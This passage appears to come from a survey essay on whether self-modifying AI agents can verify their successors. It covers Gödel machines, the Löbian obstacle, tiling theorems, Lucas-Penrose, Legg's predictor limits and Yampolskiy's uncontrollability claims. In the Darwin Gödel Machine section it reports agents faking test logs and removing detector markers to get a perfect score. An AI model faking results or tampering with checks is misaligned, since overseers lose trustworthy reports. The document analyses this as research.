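For example, let F be the gate's formal system, and suppose the current program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in F and outputs 1 if it finds such a proof. Since F is sound, the search never ends and the program scores 0. Replacing it with a program that just outputs 1 would be an improvement. But to prove this, F would have to prove that the search never succeeds, and so prove its own consistency.

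In this example F can easily prove that the new program is good, but not that the old one is bad. A possible remedy is a relaxed rule, also described by Schmidhuber, under which the machine accepts any rewrite that provably makes things no worse. Since 1 is the highest possible score, a record of the new program outputting 1 is enough proof, and every genuine improvement has such a record. For this score, a gate that follows the relaxed rule can therefore accept every improvement and no harmful change, although it will also accept some pointless changes. This is compatible with Moser and colleagues' first theorem, because the theorem concerns gates that must judge a candidate without being given a proof.

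The remedy fails for more demanding scores. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it answers every request. One such program takes any starting number, follows its Goodstein sequence and reports when the sequence reaches 0. It always answers, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. Suppose the current program answers only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, so it never answers. Replacing it with the Goodstein program would be an improvement, but a gate that relies on Peano arithmetic would reject the change under either rule. The original rule requires a proof that the new program always answers. The relaxed rule requires a proof that the new program always answers if the current one does. Peano arithmetic can't prove that either, because Goodstein's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and such a proof would therefore let it prove its own consistency. A gate that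 relies on set theory could accept the change but would miss other improvements.

An agent that needs only some good changes may not be hindered by missing infinitely many others, since it can also accept infinitely many. But it must be able to prove the benefit of enough useful changes, and this isn't guaranteed. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the Gödel machine never proves a target theorem. It would then keep its initial software forever.

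He thinks these limits shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much with an improvement that nobody can prove useful, either. But people adopt improvements without proof all the time, and for modern AI they have little choice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to an agent built on a language model. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Whether it helps depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, and nobody has axioms from which to prove the answer.

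### Changes that preserve a stated property

Proof is more practical if the agent only has to show that a change preserves some property, not that it raises expected utility. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this idea to programs that can modify the interpreter that runs them. Such systems are hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed that in one kind, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from variable names, so even replacing "1 + 1" with "2" could change what the rest of the program does.

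Amin's solution is to require each modification to come with evidence that a small, trusted checker can verify. A person, a search procedure or a language model can propose the modification. In the main example, the evidence is a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a "conservative extension" of the old one, which means roughly that existing programs keep their meaning. One accepted modification lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a modification that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it. A program can also change the conditions for accepting modifications, but only if another gate one level up approves the change.

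This rule guarantees preservation but doesn't guarantee improvement. A modification that preserves all the old results may be useless, and a system that follows the rule can't correct a wrong answer it already gives. Designers can choose a different property, such as never deleting a backup, if they can state it formally.

Amin argues that this approach has become practical because proof checkers have matured and language models can write modifications together with their proofs. Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. This is evidence that AI can now produce very long machine-checked proofs. Deciding what to prove is still harder. People can write down an interpreter's rules exactly, but a trained neural network has no comparable description of what it is supposed to do. Amin also leaves open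 which combinations of system and gate can't work at all.

### Why Löb's theorem doesn't block probabilistic trust

Armstrong's observation that probabilistic agents escape the Löbian obstacle depends on their not knowing their own probabilities exactly. The sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%" is true if the agent gives it less than 30% and false otherwise. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could work out whether the sentence was true, so no probability it gave would be right. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that consistent probabilities exist if the agent knows them only to within some margin, which can be as small as we like but not zero.

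The margin of error in an agent's knowledge of its own probabilities breaks the proof of Löb's theorem when "T proves L" is replaced with "the agent gives L a probability of at least 99%". The original proof uses the fact that if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. But an agent that gives L a probability of exactly 99% can't be sure that it does. It can be sure only that the probability is at least, say, 98.999%, and the next step of the proof needs the full 99%.

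Löb's theorem also fails for such an agent. The agent gives 0 = 1 a probability close to zero and knows this to within its margin, so it can prove that it doesn't give 0 = 1 a probability of 99%. It can therefore prove "if the agent gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 99%, then 0 = 1", because the condition is never met. If the theorem applied, the agent would also have to prove 0 = 1, which it doesn't. A proof-based agent can't reason this way, because it would have to prove that its own system doesn't prove 0 = 1.

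Armstrong removed an obstacle, but he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successor. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport gave the first basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

### When an agent has no reason to rewrite its choices

In their model, an agent's policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Some actions rewrite the policy's response to other observations. The agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to rewrite that self's choices.

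Some common decision rules fail this test. Suppose a being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses the agent $10, so an agent that takes the result into account will refuse. So before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite itself into one that would pay.

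Demski and his co-authors study an alternative called updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent of this kind always picks the response with the highest expected utility according to its initial probabilities, even after it has seen the coin. It pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. Their main theorem concerns the first version of this theory and needs five assumptions:

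- A modification changes the response to only one observation and doesn't trigger further modifications.
- Rewriting a choice is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone and making that choice anyway.
- The agent is certain that its other choices will follow its decision rule.
- The agent expects that a choice that is best considered alone is also best in combination with its present choice.
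- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever turns out to be best" as from any specific choice.

It follows that no self-modifying action has higher expected utility than the best ordinary action. For example, on Monday the paperclip maker could hard-wire itself to buy from a particular steel supplier on Friday. This gains nothing, because the machine already expects its Friday self to choose at least as well. It can expect this without knowing which supplier it will choose, and this kind of abstract trust is difficult for a proof-based agent.

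But the theorem allows the agent to be indifferent, and an indifferent agent might still make the change. The fourth assumption also excludes some simple cases. Suppose the agent must choose a red or green button twice. It is told which try it is on but has no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other try, it should choose red on this one. It can end up with $5 this way, but would get $10 if it rewrote itself to choose green.

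The fifth assumption is the most demanding. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Demski and his co-authors also warn that a learning agent can't find out whether a permanent modification was a good idea, because it will never have seen all of its consequences.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the fifth assumption. If the agent can underestimate its future choice by at most ε, then a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary action by at most the same ε. If an agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the rewards, its average error tends to zero under further assumptions about how it learns.

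An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making errors. For example, an agent that makes an error in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes only 20 errors in the first million rounds, but it will always make more. This hardly matters if each error spoils one batch of paperclips, but it matters a great deal if an error can irreversibly change the agent's goal.

The paper still needs an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, though it offers two ways to avoid it. The agent can accept a policy that may not be the best overall, or it can keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, but less and less often. The agent doesn't have to modify itself to do this, because it can test the corresponding ordinary choices instead. But some ordinary choices are also irreversible. For example, an agent that tries every combination of actions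 in a factory may burn it down.

### What logical induction proves about self-trust

Both papers draw on logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, whereas a real agent has to work them out. A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives each mathematical claim a probability and revises it as it computes more. The probabilities serve as prices in an imaginary market. The algorithm must set them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

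This requirement leads to a form of self-trust, in which the inductor defers to its later judgments without knowing the reasons for them. If the inductor could predict that it would later give a claim a higher probability, a trader could profit by buying the claim now and selling it later. Its probability today must therefore be close to the probability it expects to give later. Similarly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give a claim more than 90%, then on that supposition it already gives the claim at least about 90%.

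These results hold as the number of days tends to infinity. The discrepancies shrink to zero, but the theorem doesn't establish how soon they become small. The inductor may be badly wrong on any given day, and Demski notes that its early beliefs can be almost anything.

An inductor's self-trust also applies only to the same algorithm after more computation, and doesn't automatically extend to a successor with a different design. In his profile for a research mentoring programme, *Abram Demski*, Demski now gives priority to the question of when one inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific progress and the other represents progress in AI, so this question is closer to the problem that engineers face.

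### Adding up small risks

Small risks add up for an agent that accepts changes without being certain that they preserve its goal. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of destroying the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 changes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the changes continue at the same level of risk, the agent will almost certainly lose its goal eventually.

Now suppose the first change has a 0.1% risk and each later change is half as risky as the one before. Whether or not the risks are independent, the chance that at least one change goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate risks, which is 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% + … = 0.2%. The goal therefore has at least a 99.8% chance of surviving, even if the agent never stops modifying itself.

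The risk doesn't have to fall that fast to be acceptable in practice. If the first change has a risk of 0.1%, the second 0.1%/2, the third 0.1%/3 and so on, the risks add up to infinity, so if they are independent, the agent will eventually lose its goal. But the chance that the goal survives is still about 98.6% after a million changes, and it stays above half for more than 10³⁰⁰ changes.

Halving the risk of failure with each successive change is hard to do by testing alone. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes N independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials. Each halving of the risk doubles the number of trials, so if the first change needs 3,000, the twenty-first needs more than three billion.

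Proofs have an advantage here because many of them can share a single risk, that of a fault in the axioms or the proof checker. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 0.1%, and the agent uses the same axioms and checker to prove that each of 1,000 changes preserves its goal. The chance that a fault makes at least one of the changes go wrong is then at most 0.1%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber and his colleagues had used testing before he proposed the Gödel machine. Their programs periodically undid any self-modification that hadn't led to faster rewards. But he saw a basic problem with testing. Measuring a program's effect on the machine's whole life would take that whole life, while a proof could in principle predict the effect much sooner.

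In 2025, Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which again relied on testing. They started with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent could rewrite its own Python code but not the language model.

At each step the system selected an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent examined its own test records, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The new agent attempted a small set of programming tasks, and more if it did well. It joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

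After 80 steps, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included editing files more precisely and generating several solutions before choosing one. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025.

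Two comparisons showed that both parts of the method helped. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that were worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them.

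The best agent also outperformed the original agent when run with language models that the system hadn't used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original. This is evidence that the improvements weren't specific to one model.

The Polyglot results also illustrate the main weakness of testing, which is that selecting the version with the highest score favours versions that happen to suit the tests. The score rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 tasks that the system used during the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. This weakness is separate from the drift that a time limit can hide.

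Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a more worrying failure. In some cases an agent wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, then later read the log and treated the result as genuine. The researchers then rewarded the system for reducing such fabrications. Some versions solved the problem, but others removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions not to, and one of these got a perfect score. The researchers discovered this because the archive recorded every change.

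That failure occurred because the agent could alter the evidence that the test used, so no theorem about undecidability is needed to explain it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment. They suggest including a part that the system can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of it.

Later systems have extended the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, because the value of a rewrite in his target theorem depends on everything the rewrite leads to. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task.

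The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't modify the procedure that maintained its archive and selected parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit its procedure for making modifications, as the earlier Gödel Agent could. Editing that procedure gives a system more ways to improve, but also makes it more important to keep the tests and their records out of its reach.

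## Whether the limits hold for all intelligence, humans included

If people can reason in ways that no program can, the factory's owners might be able to verify planners that no machine could. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded in a footnote to their 2013 paper that this idea does not help. They argued that if human reasoning is computable, any difficulty that follows from Gödel's theorems also affects people, and that if people have a way around it, a machine could use the same method.

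Gödel's theorems concern consistent formal systems, and people contradict themselves, so it isn't obvious how the theorems apply to a person. The halting theorem is easier to apply because it doesn't assume consistency. If a program could simulate an engineer, she can't correctly predict for every program whether it will halt, however careful she is. The same limit applies to a team of engineers with unlimited time, provided that a program could simulate the whole team.

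Mathematicians trust their own future reasoning without worrying about Löb's theorem. If their brains are computable, there is a program that uses the same methods and trusts itself in the same way, but nobody knows how to write it or whether its trust would be justified.

### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

The philosopher John Lucas held that human reasoning isn't computable. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from four premises:

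1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, because someone could write down its built-in assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules of inference.
2. If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. A machine that fully modelled the mind could produce every truth that the mind can see.

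Lucas concluded that no machine fully models the mind. Adding a machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms doesn't avoid the problem, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can triumph in this way over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough. He compared the debate to a game in which his opponent names a definite machine as a model of the mind and Lucas points to something it can't do.

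Premise 1 survives the objection that a machine could revise what it accepts. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that the rules for adopting and dropping statements are still definite, so Gödel's method still applies. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) supports him by extending incompleteness to reasoners that may retract assertions, as long as their assertions eventually settle.

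The third premise is the weakest. Gödel's argument shows only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know this about Peano arithmetic. But the system in Lucas's argument is supposed to model the person's entire mind, so the person would have to establish that their own reasoning is consistent.

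In response to this objection, Lucas granted that people contradict themselves but thought that their contradictions were mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. An inconsistent system proves everything, whereas someone who notices a contradiction withdraws one of the two claims. He also thought that informal arguments could support our consistency, and that we have to assume it to think at all.

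These are reasonable grounds for confidence, but they don't separate people from machines. If "see" in premise 3 means "prove", people haven't proved their own consistency. If it means "have good reason to believe", a machine can too, since an agent that reasons with probabilities can be almost certain that it will never accept 0 = 1. Confidence can also be misplaced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

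Two other replies don't depend on consistency. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires knowing what the system is. If the mind is a very complicated program, people may never understand it well enough to find its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley had already turned Lucas's argument on Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it's true, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

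### Penrose's new argument

The physicist Roger Penrose published a version of Lucas's argument in 1989 and a more original one in 1994. The later argument, as Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, reconstructed it, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. She therefore also knows that F′ is sound, where F′ is F plus the assumption that F captures her reasoning.
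3. A sound system's Gödel sentence is true, so she knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But on the assumption in step 1, F′ can prove whatever she can know. This is a contradiction.

Penrose concluded that step 1 is false and that no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning. Chalmers thought step 2 was more likely to be the problem. Löb's theorem can apply to beliefs whether or not a program produces them, so a mathematician who was certain that all her own reasoning was sound could reach a contradiction even if she were not a machine. Penrose assumes she has the kind of self-trust that the paperclip maker lacked when it wanted to build a second controller.

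Later work mostly disputes Penrose's and Lucas's arguments. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can formalise the new argument in a straightforward way. It also gives a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but finds the result implausible because it relies on a pathological feature. Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (2020) uses general theorems to argue that the arithmetic Lucas attributes to the mind would be inconsistent. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by either man, but they disagree about where the arguments go wrong.

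Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that a natural formal theory of truth and provability proves this disjunction.

The debate is about idealised minds with unlimited time, as *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* makes explicit. A real engineer makes finitely many statements in her life, and a machine could reproduce a finite list. Lucas replied that what matters is what she could do in principle. That may be the right question for the philosophy of mind, but an ability she has only in principle gives her no practical advantage when she has to review a patch by a deadline.

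### Can a machine vouch for itself after all?

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) attacks the Lucas-Penrose argument by claiming that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended. Hilbert wanted to know that no actual, finite derivation ends in 0 = 1. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any derivation and produces a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1.

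The procedure works out how complex the derivation's formulas are. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. The procedure uses the appropriate definition to prove that every line of the derivation is true and that 0 = 1 is false. Peano arithmetic also proves that the procedure always works. But it can't prove the single statement "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", which is what Gödel's second theorem concerns.

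Whether this counts as a proof of consistency depends partly on the definition. The argument about A(*g*) that Weaver used shows with much less work that every such instance has a proof. Artemov rejects this kind of argument as a trick and requires one that explains why the derivations are safe. The requirement is sensible, but applying it takes an informal judgement about the proof, as Artemov acknowledges.

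Artemov thinks the result dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument. It weakens the idea that machines can't establish their own consistency, but Lucas can still point to a Gödel sentence that the machine doesn't prove. The result doesn't much help the paperclip maker, which can prove that each derivation it already has is free of contradiction but has to decide whether to build the second controller before that controller has proved anything. The method also doesn't let Peano arithmetic prove the consistency of any system that adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so an agent couldn't use it to approve a successor with those stronger axioms.

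### If Lucas and Penrose were right

The parity argument assumes that the theorems apply to everyone who tries to verify a successor. If human minds could solve problems that no program can, the theorems might limit the AI without limiting its makers. This would weaken the parity argument, but it would weaken the critics' case more, because they can't claim that undecidability stops people from verifying an AI and also hold that people are exempt from it.

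The exemption might not be very useful. Lucas claimed only that a mind can do one thing that a given machine can't. If the owners could see that ZFC is consistent, they would know that program Z, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC, is safe, but they couldn't predict from that what a network with billions of weights will do.

Artificial agents might be able to use the advantage too. The paperclip maker could hire a mathematician and use her verdicts as input. Penrose thinks consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computation can reproduce. If he is right, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same processes. Such a device could run a factory even though Lucas wouldn't call it a machine, since he used that word only for systems that follow definite rules or choose at random among permitted operations.

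### Powerful predictors must be complex

Some theorems limit what a reasoner can do, as well as what it can prove about itself. Any agent that plans has to predict the results of its actions. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could learn to predict every sequence a computer can generate.

In his model, a predictor reads the bits of a sequence so far and always halts with a guess at the next bit. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes its guesses.

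Every predictor fails completely on some sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the opposite of its guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so simple predictors fail on simple sequences. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*. Random guessing doesn't solve the problem, because the program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one.

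Predictors that meet this standard exist, and they needn't be much longer than *n* bits. One runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and bases its predictions on those that agree with the data so far. It needs the number of these programs that produce output forever built in, to determine how many to wait for. No algorithm can calculate this number for every *n*, although the number always exists.

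Legg then proves that, beyond some level of complexity, a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level. Suppose a short program searches the system's proofs for one showing that a specific predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, then outputs that predictor. The program needs only a description of the formal system, some fixed instructions and the number one million, so it is far shorter than a million bits. Because it generates the predictor, the predictor's complexity is also far below a million bits, but we know that such a powerful predictor can't be that simple. A system with enough arithmetic can prove each step of this argument, so if it also proved that the predictor was this powerful, it would contradict itself.

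Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. Stronger axioms help less here than they do with Gödel sentences, because the threshold depends on the length of the system's description, and the axiom "ZFC is consistent" adds very little to that length. Proving that a predictor can handle a million bits of complexity would require axioms that take roughly a million bits to describe.

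This limit applies to any person or machine that insists on such a proof. If the paperclip maker accepted new planners only with a proof that each could learn more complex sequences than the last, it would have to stop accepting them near the threshold. An agent that relied on tests could continue, but without the guarantee.

Legg concludes that nobody can discover extremely powerful learning algorithms mathematically, including algorithms that learn to act for rewards. This depends on his very demanding measure of power. The sequences that require complex predictors are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* bits some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*. By the 300th bit, this limit allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

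So for any sequence that anyone could compute in practice, there is a short predictor that provably works. It is far too slow to use, because it runs an exponentially growing number of programs for an exponentially growing time. Useful AI systems may need to be complex because they have limited time and data, but Legg's theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving more modest claims about a complex predictor, such as that it never orders steel from a banned supplier.

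### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, seem to draw the line between people and machines that Lucas wanted. They first called the paper *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. The later version replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning", but the core of the argument is the same. They define three properties of an AI system that can answer a question or abstain:

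- It is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people trust it if they all assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at a human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

Their main theorem is that no system has all three properties. For program verification, an AI called A examines a program and answers "well-behaved" if it concludes that the program halts on every input. In the simplest version of the proof, A always halts and doesn't use randomness. The proof uses a program built like the candidate that defeats any gate. It runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops.

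An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, and the program always stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this argument that the program is well-behaved. A can't give that answer, so by the definition it doesn't reason at a human level.

Panigrahy and Sharan also cover AI systems that may use randomness or run forever. In that version, the program receives another program P and a record of A's work, and checks that the record is genuine. If the record ends with A calling P well-behaved, the program runs P on the same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. If A is accurate, P halts, so the program halts too. But if A ever called this program well-behaved, someone could run it on its own code and the record of that verdict. Its output would then have to equal that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible for a program that halts.

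With a time limit of T steps, the trick produces a program that A can't classify in much less than T steps, which is a bound like Pérez-Acle's. But a person who trusts A has a short proof that the program won't halt within T steps. If T is 10¹⁸, the person could finish in minutes while A was still running.

The proofs are correct, but the person's advantage comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. The person proves only that the program halts if A is accurate, and A can prove the same conditional statement. A second machine, B, whose designers gave it the assumption that A is accurate, can answer the question as easily as the person can. B will have a problem program of its own, which A might be able to solve.

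The limit applies to people too. Suppose a program could simulate the reasoning of Ann, a mathematician who never makes a false claim about programs and whose colleagues trust her. If we write the problem program with a simulation of Ann in place of A, her colleagues can prove that it halts, but Ann can't say so without making a false claim. By this definition, Ann doesn't reason at a human level. The theorem separates any fixed, accurate reasoner from others who trust it, and both can be human or both can be machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general.

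The people's advantage over A also depends on the requirement that an accurate system *never* gives a false answer. If they trust A to be right only 99.9% of the time, A still does no better on the problem program, but they can no longer prove that the program halts, because it might be one that A gets wrong.

The argument also covers calibration, which requires that if A answers "halts" with some probability, the program's real probability of halting is within 0.25 of that. If A always finishes its work, there is a program that halts with at least 99% probability, but A always abstains on it. The program runs A repeatedly to estimate how often it gives each answer, then acts against the likely one. The calibration requirement allows A some uncertainty, but A must still be calibrated on every program it doesn't abstain from, including programs designed to defeat it.

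The earlier title was misleading because accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI that never made a false statement could still build a weapon, and a thermostat with a faulty display is inaccurate but harmless. The later version extends the theorem to other properties of programs, including some that matter for safety. But the theorem still limits the answers an accurate system can give about programs, and it doesn't imply that an AI as capable as people must be dangerous.

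### Yampolskiy's broader case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is unverifiable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. Gumbau Mezquita credits him with coining "unverifiability" in 2017 as an informal term for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or intelligent agents, and narrows the term to two provable obstacles, undecidability and intractability.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list dozens of such claims and helpfully rate how well each is supported:

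| Claim | Their rating |
|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem and Gödel's unprovability results | Proved |
| People can't predict a superhuman AI | Proved, but not rigorously, with a query about what "superhuman" means |
| People can't control AI | Proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions" |
| Advanced AI can't explain itself | Not proved, and the argument treats an explanation as a proof |

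So the claims that matter most for policy have the weakest support. Yampolskiy's argument about control includes an example of a degenerate condition. A machine that follows every order literally can't obey the order "Disobey!" without disobeying it. This proves that nobody can make a machine obey every possible order, but control doesn't require that, since a driver can control a car that can't carry out contradictory instructions.

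Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is true in the sense that every guarantee rests on assumptions, but it may still be possible to prove important things about a particular AI system.

Showing that a system is unverifiable doesn't by itself show that it is uncontrollable. By the survey's definition, one system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about the outcomes it wants, which doesn't require a proof. A rider can control a horse without being able to prove what it will do next. Controlling something much more intelligent may well be harder, but the halting theorem doesn't show this, because it applies however large or small the difference in intelligence is.

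The survey also lists the law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, which is more relevant. Roughly, a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. A person trying to counter each move of a much faster AI could easily run out of responses. But one response can sometimes deal with many disturbances, as a wall keeps out many kinds of animal. The law doesn't show whether people can find such a response to a superintelligence.

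The survey also assumes that any intelligent behaviour that can achieve its goals is computable. On that assumption, the survey's limits on deduction apply to people as well as AI. If a system had to be verifiable to be controllable, an AI couldn't control its successors and a company couldn't control its staff. Yampolskiy could still be right that people will lose control of advanced AI, but he would need evidence about what particular systems can do and how well people can oversee them.

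### Whom each limit binds

An ideal agent that no computer could run might avoid some of these limits. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI uses, has a short definition and quickly learns any sequence that a computer can generate. Legg's theorem doesn't apply to this method because it isn't computable. We can also imagine a device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs.

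But even such a device cannot predict every program that can consult it, because a program could query the device about whether it will halt, then do the opposite. An ideal agent could therefore know everything about less powerful programs and still be unable to predict every agent with the same powers.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Does an ideal, uncomputable agent escape? | What relaxes it |
|---|---|---|---|
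| No one can correctly judge the behaviour of every program (Rice) | Every computable reasoner | For ordinary programs, yes; for programs that can consult it, no | Accepting only programs that are easy to check |
| No gate accepts every improvement and nothing else (Moser and colleagues) | Every computable reasoner | For ordinary programs, yes; for programs that can consult it, no | Rejecting doubtful changes, or scoring programs within a time limit |
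| A checker that is right about every program needs about as long as the program takes to run (Pérez-Acle) | Every computable reasoner | Yes, if its computing power is unlimited | Choosing programs with a simple structure |
| A consistent system can't prove its own consistency (Gödel) | Anyone who relies only on proofs from one computable set of axioms | Yes, if it simply knows every truth of arithmetic | Stronger axioms, if there is reason to believe them |
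| An agent can't prove that an equal reasons soundly (the Löbian obstacle) | Agents that act only on proofs | Yes, if it acts on expected reward, as AIXI does | Stronger axioms than the successor's, or acting on probabilities |
| A predictor must be about as complex as the hardest sequences it is sure to learn (Legg) | Every computable predictor | Yes, by Solomonoff's method | Leaving out sequences that take too long to compute |
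| Above a threshold, no one can prove that a predictor is that powerful (Legg) | Anyone who requires a proof in one formal system | Yes, if it can find out without a proof | Testing, much longer axioms or a weaker standard of power |
| An accurate reasoner can't solve a problem built to contradict its answer (Panigrahy and Sharan) | Every computable reasoner | No, if the problem can consult it | Asking a different reasoner |
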